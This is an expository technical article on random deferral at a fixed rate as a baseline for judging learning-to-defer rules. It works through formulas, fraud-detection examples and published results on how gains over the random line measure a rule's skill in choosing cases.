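# Random deferral at a fixed rate as a baseline for human-AI collaboration when humans are more accurate on average

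## Deferral to humans and the idea of a random baseline

Random deferral is a baseline for systems in which a machine-learning model decides some cases and people decide the rest. It sends a set number of randomly chosen cases to people and keeps the model's answer on the others. If the people are more accurate than the model on average, this should make the whole system more accurate than the model alone, because each deferred case goes to what is, on average, the better judge. A method meant to choose cases well therefore has to outperform random deferral of the same number of cases, since improving on the model alone is weak evidence that it chooses well.

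### A bank, a model and a team of analysts

*FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank that must accept or decline each application for a new account. A wrong decision can let in a fraudster or leave an honest person without an account or access to credit. A model scores each application by how likely it is to be fraudulent. The bank processes applications in batches, for example one per working day. In each batch, the model flags a fraction of the applications with the highest scores, human analysts make the final decision on those, and the bank accepts the rest automatically. The dataset's million applications are artificial, modelled on anonymised records from a real bank, and its fifty analysts are simulated, but the workflow is common in fraud prevention.

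Deferral means sending a case to a human, whose answer is used instead of the model's. The deferral rate, r, is the share of cases sent to humans. A deferral rule is any procedure for choosing those cases. Under the bank's rule, the cases with the highest fraud scores go to humans. Alves and colleagues also test a variant that declines the cases with the top 5% of scores outright, sends the next highest to analysts until they reach capacity, and accepts the rest.

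A capacity constraint is a limit on how many cases each person can handle in a given period. *FiFAR* lists these limits in a table with a row for each batch and a column for each analyst. If a batch has 5,000 applications and the deferral rate is 0.2, the team reviews 1,000, or twenty for each of fifty analysts with equal capacity. In some scenarios individual capacities vary around the equal share, and in some half the team is unavailable for each batch. The length of the period also matters, because an analyst who can review 400 cases in a month cannot review them all in one day. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) lists availability, workload and staffing as possible sources of such limits.

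### The procedure for random deferral

1. Fix the deferral rate r before seeing any results.
2. From a batch of N cases, draw rN by chance, so that every case has the same probability of selection whatever its features and whatever the model's score for it.
3. Hand the drawn cases to the team, giving nobody more than their capacity allows, and treat the team's answers as final.
4. Keep the model's answer on the other (1 − r)N cases.
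5. Count the correct answers over the whole batch.

A single draw can be lucky, so an evaluator either averages many draws or calculates the expected accuracy directly. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) uses the direct calculation, which places its random baseline on the straight line between the model's accuracy and the expert's.

Step 4 requires a cut-off for declining applications, which the bank's everyday workflow lacks. In that workflow, the bank accepts every application the analysts do not see, which is tolerable only because the analysts see all the most suspicious ones. Random deferral at a rate of 0.2 leaves about four fifths of the suspicious applications to the model, so it needs a cut-off to decide which to decline. The *FiFAR* model's cut-off is a score of 0.051, which Alves and colleagues chose so that the model would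 wrongly decline 5% of legitimate applications. At that setting, the model caught 57.9% of the fraud in the validation data (records held back from training). In the batch above, random deferral would apply this cut-off to 4,000 applications and send the other 1,000, most of them unremarkable, to the analysts.

Random deferral chooses which cases go to humans at random, but this literature also uses "random" for the choice of which person receives a case. According to Alves and colleagues, flagged applications ordinarily go to analysts at random, a practice that a learned assignment method would replace. The applications themselves are not flagged at random. Similarly, Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, describe online shops where fraud analysts see the cases on which the model is less confident. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*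 (2026) uses a comparison method that keeps the classifier's answer when the classifier's confidence is at least 0.5 and otherwise picks one of the available experts uniformly at random. A method that beats it may have chosen better cases, better experts, or both.

### Why the rate comes first

In the online shops that Leitão and colleagues use as their running example, thousands of purchases arrive every day, and analysts can review only a small fraction of them, perhaps 5%. The size of the team sets this rate before anyone designs a deferral rule, so the rule only determines which 5% the analysts see. Such a shop can't use a rule that has to defer 40% of purchases to perform well.

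Accuracies at different deferral rates are also not comparable. If the people are better on average, a poor rule can achieve high accuracy just by deferring more often. Soen and colleagues ran an experiment that shows this, though their "expert" was a larger neural network, not a person. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, deferring the 20% of images on which the small network was least confident gave an accuracy of 68.21%. Random deferral at the same rate gave 66.03%, so using confidence raised accuracy by about two percentage points. Random deferral at a rate of 75% gave 68.34%, slightly above the confidence rule, because it sent many more images to the larger network.

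Many methods do not take a deferral rate as an input. They apply a fixed penalty to each deferral, and the rate results from the trade-off between that penalty and the errors avoided. Soen and colleagues point out that the penalty can be seen as a softened version of a hard cap on the rate, and that finding the penalty that yields a given rate may require retraining the rule repeatedly. The usual solution is to have the rule score every case, sort the cases by score, and defer from the top of the list until the quota is full. Evaluators can then compare any method that produces a ranking with random deferral at exactly the same rate, r. Fixing r beforehand also prevents an evaluator from trying many rates and reporting only the one that makes the method look best.

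### Other reference points

Random deferral is one of several yardsticks for a deferral rule, and each answers its own question.

| Reference point | Cases that go to people | What a comparison with it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | None | Whether bringing in people helps at all |
| Humans alone | All | Whether using the model costs accuracy that people with enough time would have kept |
| Random deferral | A share r, drawn by chance | Whether the choice of cases adds anything to the people's higher average accuracy |
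| Confidence-based deferral | The share r on which the model is least confident | Whether a learned rule adds anything to the model's own uncertainty |
| Perfect routing | The best possible share r, given knowledge of who will be right on each case | How much room for improvement remains |

Complementarity means beating both the model alone and the humans alone, which is a separate and harder test. Confidence-based deferral needs no training beyond the model's own. The evaluator sorts the cases by the probability the model assigns to its top answer and defers those with the lowest probabilities to humans.

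Perfect routing fills the human quota first with cases that only the human would get right. It then adds cases where the choice makes no difference because both the human and the model would be right or both would be wrong. If the quota is still not full, it adds cases that only the model would get right. No working system can do this, since nobody knows in advance who will be right.

A real rule has to go by what is visible about the case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best rule of that kind for a system that counts only errors and faces no limit on deferrals. Write X for the visible features, Y for the correct answer and M for the expert's answer. The rule defers a case with features x when

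$$\max_y P(Y=y \mid X=x) \le P(M=Y \mid X=x),$$

that is, when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the best possible guess from the features. At a fixed rate, the natural adaptation ranks cases by the gap between the two probabilities and defers those where the expert's lead is largest. This will usually still fall short of perfect routing, because two cases can look identical and the expert can be right on one and wrong on the other.

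### Deferral, abstention and assistance

Deferral is easy to confuse with abstention, in which the model withholds its answer and nobody else in the system under evaluation supplies one. Selective classification works this way. It limits how often the model may decline to answer and, as Mozannar and Sontag note, assumes no expert downstream. The score covers only the cases the model answered. Dropping a fifth of the cases at random leaves the expected accuracy on the rest unchanged, so any gain over the model's ordinary accuracy comes from selection. Under deferral, humans answer the removed cases, so even random deferral raises expected overall accuracy when humans are more accurate on average.

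In assistance, the human sees the model's answer and then decides every case, as a judge does after reading a risk score before a bail hearing. Content moderation on large platforms is closer to deferral, because an algorithm removes the easily detectable material and human moderators screen the rest.

A model can defer to a human and advise them on the same case. Fraud analysts often see the model's score for the cases it defers to them, and most of the simulated analysts in *FiFAR* rely on that score to some degree. This still counts as deferral because the analyst gives the final answer, but any comparison then uses the accuracy of people who have seen the score. Leitão and colleagues point out that some training methods let the model specialise in the cases it keeps, which makes it of little use as an adviser on the cases it hands over.

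### From the reject option to learning to defer

The idea that a classifier should sometimes decline to answer goes back to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. In 1970, Chow analysed the trade-off between a classifier's error rate and its rejection rate. In that framework, every rejection carries the same penalty c, and the best policy is to answer only when the classifier is at least 1 − c confident. If c is 0.1, for example, the classifier answers only when it is at least 90% confident. Later work kept the constant penalty and improved the method, for instance by training a separate function, the rejector, alongside the classifier.

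Using a constant penalty for rejection amounts to assuming that whoever receives the rejected cases is equally good at all of them. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel dropped that assumption in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), which introduced learning to defer, where a deferral rule is trained on data about where the model and the humans are right or wrong. Their training objective replaces the constant penalty with the human decision-maker's actual loss on each rejected case. The two objectives coincide if the human's loss is the same on every case, so the older approach is a special case. They illustrate the difference with a model that detects melanoma but is unreliable on the non-pigmented kind. A confidence rule passes those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty and save the doctor's time for other cases.

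Madras and colleagues used real data on criminal reoffending and patients' health, with simulated decision-makers who had information that the model lacked. They made one decision-maker inconsistent by flipping its answers with a probability of 30% on part of the population, such as younger defendants, which left it less accurate overall than the model. On the reoffending data, learning to defer was more accurate than rejection learning at every deferral rate, and the best deferring systems were more accurate than both the decision-maker and an ordinary classifier. The deferring models sent more cases from the group where the decision-maker was reliable and fewer from the other. Madras and colleagues compared learning to defer with rejection learning at matched deferral rates, but not with random deferral. Random deferral would have been a weak baseline with the inconsistent decision-maker,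 because deferring at random to someone less accurate than the model lowers expected accuracy.

Mozannar and Sontag extended the approach to problems with many classes by treating "defer" as one more label the classifier can output. Their training objective always rewards the correct label, and also rewards "defer" on examples the expert got right. They proved that minimising this objective over all possible functions recovers the best rule given above, a guarantee that the 2018 objective lacked. Other researchers leave the original model unchanged and train only the deferral rule, which is useful when retraining a large model would cost too much.

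Research on deferral was slow to account for limited human capacity. Leitão and colleagues called this a blind spot in 2022, because a method that picks the best decision-maker for each case separately will send every case to the best analyst, who should get only the hardest ones. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) likewise found that existing work neglected the effect of limited human capacity. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) proposed assigning all the cases together, subject to each person's limit. Even in 2026, most studies still had one model and one human. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) goes beyond a fixed quota by letting the cost of a deferral vary with the state of the system, because reviewers can take on only so much work at a time.

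## The expected accuracy of random deferral

If a model is right on a share $a_M$ of all cases and the humans would be right on a share $a_H$, random deferral at rate r has an expected accuracy of

$$E[A] = (1-r)\,a_M + r\,a_H.$$

Expected accuracy is a linear function of the deferral rate r. It rises from the model's accuracy at r = 0, when no cases go to humans, to the humans' accuracy at r = 1, when all cases do. The slope is the average human advantage, $a_H - a_M$, which is human accuracy minus model accuracy over all cases.

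### Derivation

Number the cases in a batch from 1 to N. Let $M_i$ be 1 if the model is right on case i and 0 if it is wrong, and let $H_i$ be the same for the human. Let $D_i$ be 1 if case i goes to the human and 0 if it stays with the model. The accuracy of the whole system is then

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[(1-D_i)M_i + D_iH_i\big] = a_M + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i\,(H_i-M_i).$$

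The middle expression has one term for the model and one for the human. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) splits the expected accuracy of a deferral system on a single case in the same way. The expression on the right is easier to work with. It starts from the model's accuracy and adds the effect of each deferral, which is +1 correct answer if only the human is right, −1 if only the model is right, and 0 otherwise.

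The analysis so far applies to any way of picking cases. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) proves the corresponding result for two classifiers: two deferral rules give the same accuracy if and only if they have the same expected product of the deferral decision and the accuracy difference between the classifiers.

Random deferral makes that product easy to evaluate. Every case has the same probability r of going to the human, whatever its value of $H_i - M_i$, so r can replace $D_i$ in the expectation:

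$$E[A] = a_M + r\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(H_i-M_i) = a_M + r\,(a_H-a_M).$$

Rearranging gives the formula at the top of the section. In *I Know What I Don't Know*, Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025) draw this line between the accuracies of a small model and a large one.

### The two assumptions

The derivation assumes that the choice of cases to defer is independent of whether the model or the human is right. A random number generator guarantees this, but a more convenient rule may not. Suppose a bank deferred the first 200 applications of each day, and applications sent overnight were unusually often fraudulent. The deferred sample would then contain too many fraudulent applications, on which the model or the analysts might be especially accurate. The bank could instead defer every application whose number ends in 3 or 7, provided the last digit is unrelated to who is right.

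The calculation also treats $H_i$ as fixed, which assumes that the analyst gives the same answer to case i whether it arrives alone or with 400 others, and whether the others are easy or hard. Real people may not behave like this, and if their accuracy changes with the deferral rate, expected accuracy is no longer a linear function of that rate.

Both assumptions affect how an evaluator should measure $a_H$. $a_H$ has to be the humans' accuracy over all cases, including those they would not normally see. A bank whose analysts have only reviewed the most suspicious applications does not know this number, since the analysts may be more or less accurate on ordinary ones. The bank can estimate it by having them review a random sample. If they are right on 88% of 200 cases drawn at random from 1,000, the standard error is about two percentage points. Any error in $a_H$ is multiplied by r in the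 baseline, so at a deferral rate of 20% a two-point error shifts the baseline by only 0.4 points.

### A batch of 1,000 cases

Take a batch of 1,000 cases for which both the model's answer and the human's answer are on record:

| | Human right | Human wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Model wrong | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

The model is 80% accurate, and the humans are 88% accurate on average. At a deferral rate of r = 20%, the expected accuracy of random deferral is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 88% = 81.6%.

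Counting cases gives the same result. A random 200 of the 1,000 contains, on average, a fifth of each cell: 144 cases that both get right, 32 that only the human gets right, 16 that only the model gets right and 8 that both get wrong. Sending them to humans corrects 32 errors and introduces 16, so the expected number of correct answers rises from 800 to 816.

Deferring 200 cases for review avoids 16 errors on average, or one for every 12.5 deferrals. This ratio is the same at every deferral rate r. Random deferral has an expected accuracy of 80.8% at a rate of 10%, 84% at 50% and 86% at 75%.

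The expected accuracy depends only on the two totals, 800 and 880, and not on whether the model and the humans make mistakes on the same cases. Rabanser and colleagues assume that the larger of their two models never errs where the smaller one is right. Applied to this batch, their assumption would mean 800 cases that both the model and the humans get right, 80 that only the humans get right and 120 that both get wrong. Random deferral at 20% would still have an expected accuracy of 81.6%, although there would be much less to gain from choosing which cases to defer.

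### Why improving on the model alone shows no skill

When humans are more accurate on average, expected accuracy rises linearly with the deferral rate. In the example, deferring half the cases at random cuts errors by a fifth, from the model's 200 to 160. A developer could report that reduction as a success even though the deferral rule uses no information about the cases.

A deferral rule can be less accurate than random deferral and still improve on the model. Suppose a rule defers 200 cases, including 20 that only the human gets right and 10 that only the model gets right. The system's accuracy rises to 81%, one point above the model alone and 0.6 points below the expected accuracy of random deferral.

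*System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) reports a similar result, with a slower reasoning model in place of the human. Bailo had small, fast models choose commands in the game Doom, and counted a choice as correct if it agreed with a rule-based labeller. One of the small models, Strands Decider, was right on 59% of 600 questions, and the reasoning model was right on 69%. Deferring the half of the questions on which Strands Decider was least confident raised accuracy to 63%. Deferring a random half has an expected accuracy of 64%, so the four-point improvement is not evidence that the small model's confidence picked out the right questions to defer. At a deferral rate of 30%, the confidence rule scored two points below random deferral, with a 95% interval for the difference from six points below to two points above.

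The same problem affects some summary measures. *RouteLLM* (2024), which sends each query to either a strong or a weak language model, scores a router by the share of the performance gap between the two models that it recovers. A router that picks queries at random is expected to recover a share of the gap equal to the share of queries it sends to the strong model. Recovering half the gap is therefore a good result if the router sends 20% of queries to the strong model, but no better than chance if it sends 50%. *RouteLLM* notes the extreme case of a trivial router that always calls the strong model and so recovers the whole gap without saving any money.

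### When the two are equal or the model is better

If the model and the humans are equally accurate on average, the line is flat, because random deferral has the same expected accuracy as the model alone at every rate. An improvement over the model alone that is too large to be luck is then evidence of good selection. Another pairing in Bailo's experiment was nearly equal. A small model called Laya was right on 56% of the questions, and the larger model, with its reasoning switched off, was right on 58%. Random deferral at 30% would add about half a point. Deferring by confidence at that rate gave 64%, so nearly all of the improvement came from the choice of questions.

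When the human and the machine are equally accurate on average, choosing which cases to defer can beat random deferral only if each is more accurate than the other on some cases. *To Ask or Not to Ask* works through an example in which the expected accuracy is one half on every case, whichever party decides, so no deferral rule can improve on that. The paper gets a higher accuracy only by going beyond deferral and combining the machine's signal with information from the expert.

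If the model is more accurate, the line slopes downwards. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (Li, 2026) reports such a case, again with a second model in place of people. Li trained a small model to read reports of medical trials and classify whether a treatment significantly raised an outcome, significantly lowered it or made no significant difference. It was right on 92.7% of 1,218 test questions. The larger general-purpose model it could defer to was right on only 87.5%, because it had not been trained on the task. The exact expected accuracy of random deferral was 92.2% at a rate of 10%, 91.7% at 20% and 90.1% at 50%.

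When the model is more accurate on average, a deferral rule can beat random deferral and still do worse than the model alone, so the model alone is the comparison that matters for deployment. In Bailo's experiment, a small model trained on the game answered 86% of questions correctly, against 69% for the reasoning model. Deferring the 30% of questions the small model was least confident about to the reasoning model gave 84% accuracy, three points better than random deferral but two points worse than the small model alone. Li had seen an earlier version of the medical model lose accuracy at every deferral rate tested, and so set the released model's rate to zero.

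### The spread of a single draw

How far a single draw is likely to land from the expected accuracy depends on the differences $H_i - M_i$. In the example, this difference is +1 for 160 cases, −1 for 80 and 0 for the remaining 760. Its mean is 0.08, and its variance is

$$\sigma^2 = 0.16 + 0.08 - 0.08^2 = 0.2336.$$

Random deferral samples without replacement, since no case can go to the humans twice. The standard deviation of the system's accuracy is therefore

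$$\text{SD}(A) = \sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{N-1}\,\sigma^2} = \sqrt{\frac{0.2\times 0.8}{999}\times 0.2336} \approx 0.0061,$$

or about 0.6 percentage points. Roughly 95% of draws give an accuracy between 80.4% and 82.8%. Fewer than one draw in a hundred fails to improve on the model. The spread is widest at a rate of 50%, where it reaches about 0.8 points, and it vanishes at 0% and 100%, where there is nothing left to draw.

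Unlike the expected accuracy, the standard deviation depends on how much the two parties' errors overlap. If the humans were right on every case that the model gets right, the standard deviation at a 20% deferral rate would fall to about 0.3 points, and no draw could be less accurate than the model alone. If the humans and the model were never wrong on the same case, it would rise to about 0.7 points.

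Batch size matters more. With 10,000 cases in the same proportions, the standard deviation is about 0.2 points. With 100 cases it is about 1.9 points, more than the expected gain of 1.6, so a small firm that tried random deferral for one day could easily see accuracy fall.

This spread is noise that an evaluator can avoid. Suppose a deferral rule has no skill and scores exactly 81.6%. If the evaluator compares it with one random draw from a single seed, the rule will appear better by 0.6 points or more about one time in six. Running ten seeds and reporting only the lowest score makes the bias worse, because that score will average about 80.7%.

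Averaging many draws reduces the noise. *Route to Reason* (2025) chooses among several models and reasoning strategies for each question, and its random baseline is the average of 50 runs. Averaging 50 draws would cut the standard deviation in the 1,000-case example to below 0.1 points. The exact expectation has no sampling noise and is easier to compute, since it requires only the two accuracies. Simulation is still useful for showing how much results would vary from day to day in a system that actually deferred at random.

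Calculating the expectation exactly removes the uncertainty from randomly choosing which cases to defer, but not the uncertainty from the sample of cases. Another 1,000 cases would have different totals. In Li's results, only the small medical model was right on 100 of the 1,218 questions, and only the larger model was right on 37. By the formula above, single draws at a rate of 20% would have a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. Although Li calculated the expectation exactly, its 95% interval runs from 89.9% to 93.2%, because Li resampled the articles behind the questions to allow for the chance that other articles would have been easier or harder.

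### Teams of unequal accuracy

With several analysts, $a_H$ is an average over the team, and each analyst's weight is the share of the deferred cases that they receive. If analyst j has accuracy $a_j$ and receives a share $w_j$, then

$$E[A] = (1-r)\,a_M + r\sum_j w_j a_j.$$

This requires that the division of cases among the analysts is also independent of who is right on them.

Suppose a model is 80% accurate and two analysts are 92% and 78% accurate. If the analysts share the deferred cases equally, their average accuracy is 85%, and randomly deferring 20% of cases gives the system an expected accuracy of 81%. If the weaker analyst works three times as many hours and therefore receives three-quarters of the deferred cases, the analysts' average falls to 81.5% and the system's expected accuracy to 80.3%. The expected gain over the model alone drops from 1 percentage point to 0.3, even though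 the analysts and the deferral rate are the same.

The team is more accurate than the model on average in both arrangements, but the weaker analyst is less accurate than the model. Each case deferred to the weaker analyst lowers the expected number of correct answers by 0.02, while each case deferred to the stronger one raises it by 0.12. If 200 cases in a batch of 1,000 are deferred, 50 to the stronger analyst and 150 to the weaker, the expected gain is six correct answers minus three, or three overall. Deferring only the stronger analyst's 50 cases would keep the full gain of six. Random deferral to this team beats the model as long as the stronger analyst takes more than one seventh of the deferred cases.

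For the line to stay straight, each analyst's share of the deferred cases must also stay fixed as r changes. Suppose the bank fills the stronger analyst's quota of 50 cases before it sends any to the weaker one. Expected accuracy then rises from 80% to 80.6% over the first 50 deferrals and declines slowly after that. An evaluator should compute the baseline from the number of cases each analyst receives at the given deferral rate, because an unweighted average of their accuracies can be off by several percentage points.

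How the deferred cases are divided among experts matters less when the experts are similarly accurate. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* includes an experiment with three simulated experts built from groups of human annotations, with accuracies of 44.5%, 44.3% and 43.2%. Dividing the cases equally among them gives an expected accuracy of 44% on those cases, and any other division would change that by at most 0.8 points.

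### Unequal error costs

Accuracy counts every error equally, but a bank may lose far more from a missed fraud than from a wrongly declined customer. The derivation works just as well with costs. Replace $M_i$ and $H_i$ with the cost of the model's answer and the cost of the human's answer on case i, and the expected cost of random deferral is

$$E[C] = (1-r)\,c_M + r\,c_H,$$

where $c_M$ and $c_H$ are the average costs per case if the model or the humans decided everything. "Better on average" now means a lower average cost, and the ranking can differ from the ranking by accuracy.

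Suppose the 1,000 cases are applications for bank accounts. The model's 200 errors are 10 missed frauds and 190 wrongly declined customers, while the humans' 120 errors are 30 missed frauds and 90 wrongly declined customers. If a missed fraud costs ten times as much as a wrongly declined customer, and we count each declined customer as one unit, the model's errors cost 10 × 10 + 190 = 290 and the humans' errors cost 30 × 10 + 90 = 390. The humans' errors cost more even though the humans are more accurate by eight percentage points. Randomly deferring 20% of the cases to the humans therefore raises expected accuracy from 80% to 81.6% but also raises expected cost from 290 to 310.

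Random deferral saves money only when a missed fraud costs less than five times as much as a declined customer. At exactly five times, the humans' and the AI's errors cost the same, and above that the humans' errors cost more, so random deferral loses money. An evaluator therefore has to set the costs before determining whether deferring more cases at random helps or hurts, and has to use the same costs to score the deferral rule and random deferral.

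Each deferral can include a fee for the human's time, which adds r times the fee to the expected cost. If every error costs one unit, the humans in the example save an average of 0.08 units per deferred case, so random deferral lowers the expected cost only if a review costs less than that. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* sets the fee for consulting an expert at a twentieth of the cost of an error. Costs can also vary by case and by expert, as *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes for the usual learning-to-defer objective, so a missed fraud of £10,000 can count for more than one of £100. The expected cost of random deferral is still linear in r, provided that $c_M$ and $c_H$ are averages over all the cases and, for a team, that $c_H$ weights each analyst's average cost by their share of the deferrals.

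## What a gain over random deferral shows

A deferral rule's selection gain is its accuracy minus the expected accuracy of random deferral at the same rate. For any rule, this gain equals the covariance between being deferred and the difference between the human's correctness and the model's:

$$A_{\text{rule}} - E[A_{\text{random}}] = \operatorname{Cov}(D,\,H-M).$$

Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be high on the same cases. A positive selection gain therefore means that the rule tends to defer cases where the humans' advantage over the model is larger than average.

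### Deriving the covariance

As the previous section showed, accuracy under any deferral rule is the model's accuracy plus the average of $D_i(H_i-M_i)$, where $D_i$, $H_i$ and $M_i$ record whether case i is deferred and whether the human and the model are right on it. Subtracting the expected accuracy of random deferral at the same rate removes the model's accuracy from the expression:

$$A_{\text{rule}} - E[A_{\text{random}}] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i\,(H_i-M_i) - r\,(a_H-a_M).$$

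The deferral rate r is the mean of $D_i$, and $a_H - a_M$ is the mean of $H_i - M_i$. So the right-hand side is the mean of a product minus the product of the means, which is the covariance. If errors have unequal costs, the same steps work with $H_i - M_i$ replaced by the money each deferral saves.

The supplement to *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* starts from the same accuracy formula, written with probabilities. If $\eta_1(x)$ and $\eta_2(x)$ are the probabilities that the first and second classifier are right on a case with features x, and D(x) is the rule's decision, then accuracy is

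$$A = P(\text{first classifier right}) + E\big[D(x)\,(\eta_2(x)-\eta_1(x))\big].$$

Subtracting the accuracy of random deferral at the same rate from a rule's accuracy gives the covariance between D(x) and $\eta_2(x) - \eta_1(x)$. No real rule can separate cases with identical features by whether the human will get them right, so a rule can improve on random deferral only through the part of the human's advantage that the features predict.

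The covariance is easier to interpret as a comparison of two averages. Write $\Delta_{\text{def}}$ for human accuracy minus model accuracy on the deferred cases, and $\Delta_{\text{all}}$ for the average human advantage over all cases. Then

$$\text{selection gain} = r\,(\Delta_{\text{def}} - \Delta_{\text{all}}).$$

An evaluator can also use this form to decide what data to collect. Once the correct answers are known, a bank can calculate $\Delta_{\text{def}}$ from its records, because both the model and the analysts have judged the deferred applications. To estimate $\Delta_{\text{all}}$, it needs the random sample of reviews described earlier.

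### Two rules on the same 1,000 cases

In the batch of 1,000 cases from the previous section, the model is right on 800 and the humans on 880. Only the humans are right on 160 cases, and only the model is right on 80. Suppose two rules each defer 200 cases:

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred cases that only the human gets right | 60 | 30 |
| Deferred cases that only the model gets right | 10 | 20 |
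| Deferred cases where the choice makes no difference | 130 | 150 |
| System accuracy | 85.0% | 81.0% |
| Improvement over the model alone | 5.0 points | 1.0 point |
| Part due to the average human advantage | 1.6 points | 1.6 points |
| Part due to selection | 3.4 points | −0.6 points |

Rule A corrects 60 errors and introduces 10, which raises the number of correct answers from 800 to 850. On the 200 cases it defers, the humans lead the model by 50 correct answers, or 25 percentage points, compared with 8 points over the whole batch. Multiplying the 17-point difference by the deferral rate of 0.2 gives the selection gain of 3.4 points.

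Rule B does worse than random deferral because the humans lead by only 5 points on the cases it defers, less than their average lead.

Perfect routing at this rate would defer all 160 cases that only the humans get right and reach 96% accuracy, a selection gain of 14.4 points. Rule A achieves just under a quarter of that gain.

### Whether luck could explain the result

The accuracy of a single random draw at this rate has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. Rule A is 5.6 standard deviations above the expected accuracy of random deferral, and fewer than one random draw in a million would do as well. Rule B is one standard deviation below it, and roughly one random draw in six would do as badly. These 1,000 cases therefore give no evidence that rule B is better than chance, but they don't show that it is worse.

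The number of standard deviations has a simple formula. If ρ is the correlation between $D_i$ and $H_i - M_i$, then

$$z = \frac{\text{selection gain}}{\text{SD of random draws}} = \rho\,\sqrt{N-1}.$$

Testing a rule against random deferral is therefore the same as testing whether this correlation is zero. It is 0.18 for rule A and −0.03 for rule B. Rule B's correlation is so weak that an evaluator would need about 4,000 cases before the shortfall reached two standard deviations.

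This test treats the 1,000 cases as fixed and checks whether a random selection among them could have done as well. The gain on the next 1,000 cases is more uncertain because those cases will differ. If the batch is a random sample of the bank's work, the standard error of rule A's selection gain is about 0.7 points, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 2.1 to 4.7. Rule B's interval runs from about −1.8 to 0.6. An evaluator can get such intervals by resampling the cases many times and recomputing both the random line and the rule's score each time.

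The test also assumes that the developer evaluated only one rule. If a developer tries twenty unrelated rules that are no better than random deferral and reports the best, its expected selection gain on this batch is about 1.1 points. Choosing the rule on one set of cases and measuring its gain on another removes that bias.

### How a rule can fall below random deferral

The covariance splits into a part for the humans and a part for the model:

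$$\operatorname{Cov}(D,\,H-M) = \operatorname{Cov}(D,H) - \operatorname{Cov}(D,M).$$

A confidence rule chooses which cases to defer using only the model's confidence. If the model is less accurate on low-confidence cases, Cov(D, M) is negative, which contributes to a gain. But if people are also less accurate on those cases, Cov(D, H) is negative too, which reduces or eliminates the gain.

Suppose the humans and the model are both wrong on 20 of the cases that rule A defers and on 30 of those that rule B defers. The cases rule B defers are harder than average for the model, which is right on 70% of them compared with 80% overall. But the humans' accuracy falls further, from 88% overall to 75%, so their lead over the model shrinks from 8 points to 5. On the cases rule A defers, the model's accuracy falls to 60% and the humans' only to 85%, so their lead grows to 25 points.

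A rule can also score below random deferral even if none of its deferrals lowers accuracy. Deferring a case that the human and the AI would both get wrong leaves accuracy unchanged, whereas a random deferral in this batch adds 0.08 correct answers on average. A rule that used its whole quota on cases where the choice makes no difference would score 80%, 1.6 points below random deferral.

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* gives a condition under which confidence is the best possible guide to when to defer. Ranking cases by the first classifier's probability of being right must give the same order as ranking them by how much that probability exceeds the second classifier's. This holds if the second classifier is equally likely to be right on every case, since Cov(D, H) is then zero and only the model's errors matter.

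The paper identifies three situations in which the condition can fail:

- The second classifier is a specialist. A confidence rule may send it cases outside its speciality, where it does worse than the first.
- Some labels are wrong at random. Both classifiers then perform at chance level on the affected cases, but the first classifier's low confidence still causes the rule to defer them.
- The data differ between training and use, and the first classifier's confidence becomes a poor guide to its accuracy.

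The label-noise experiments gave random labels to the training images of 10 or 25 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. Trained deferral rules beat confidence-based deferral over a wide range of deferral rates, because they could learn not to defer images where the first classifier's confidence was extremely low. The same happened on Mini-ImageNet, which the supplement uses as a real example of label noise. The supplement also plots how often the first classifier was wrong and the second right at each level of confidence. In the settings where confidence-based deferral did poorly, the second classifier corrected the first less often than the first's low confidence suggested.

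Soen and colleagues report a deferral rule that did clearly worse than random deferral, even though the expert was more accurate on average. On ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, their base network was right on 67.57% of test images and their expert network on 70.79%. One version of their method deferred 75% of the images and reached 68.69%, which is more than a point above the base network alone but below the 69.99% expected from random deferral at the same rate. Bad luck is not a plausible explanation. With about 40,000 test images, choosing at random which ones to defer would give an accuracy with a standard deviation below 0.2 points, however the two networks' errors overlapped. This version's two tuning parameters, one for each network, had very different values, and versions in which the two were similar generally did better.

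### Matching rates and counting human time

Comparing a rule at rate r with random deferral at a different rate s mixes selection with the amount of human work:

$$A_{\text{rule}}(r) - E[A_{\text{random}}(s)] = \text{selection gain} + (r-s)(a_H-a_M).$$

In the example, every ten percentage points of extra deferral add 0.8 points to the apparent gain. The extra deferral can be accidental. Soen and colleagues describe the common practice of choosing a score threshold on validation data so that the rule defers a target share of cases. If the threshold defers 20% of validation cases but 30% of test cases, a rule with no skill will seem to beat random deferral by 0.8 points when the baseline uses the 20% rate. The evaluator should compute the baseline at the rate the rule reached on the test cases.

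The random line can also convert a selection gain into human time. When humans are more accurate on average, the equivalent deferral rate is the rate at which random deferral would be expected to match the rule:

$$r_{\text{eq}} = r \times \frac{\Delta_{\text{def}}}{\Delta_{\text{all}}}.$$

Rule A's equivalent rate is 0.2 × 25/8, or 62.5%. For every 1,000 cases, the bank would have to send 625 randomly chosen ones to its analysts to match what rule A achieves with 200. If each review takes five minutes, rule A saves about 35 hours compared with random deferral. Rule B's equivalent rate is 12.5%, so 125 random reviews would do as well, on average, as its 200.

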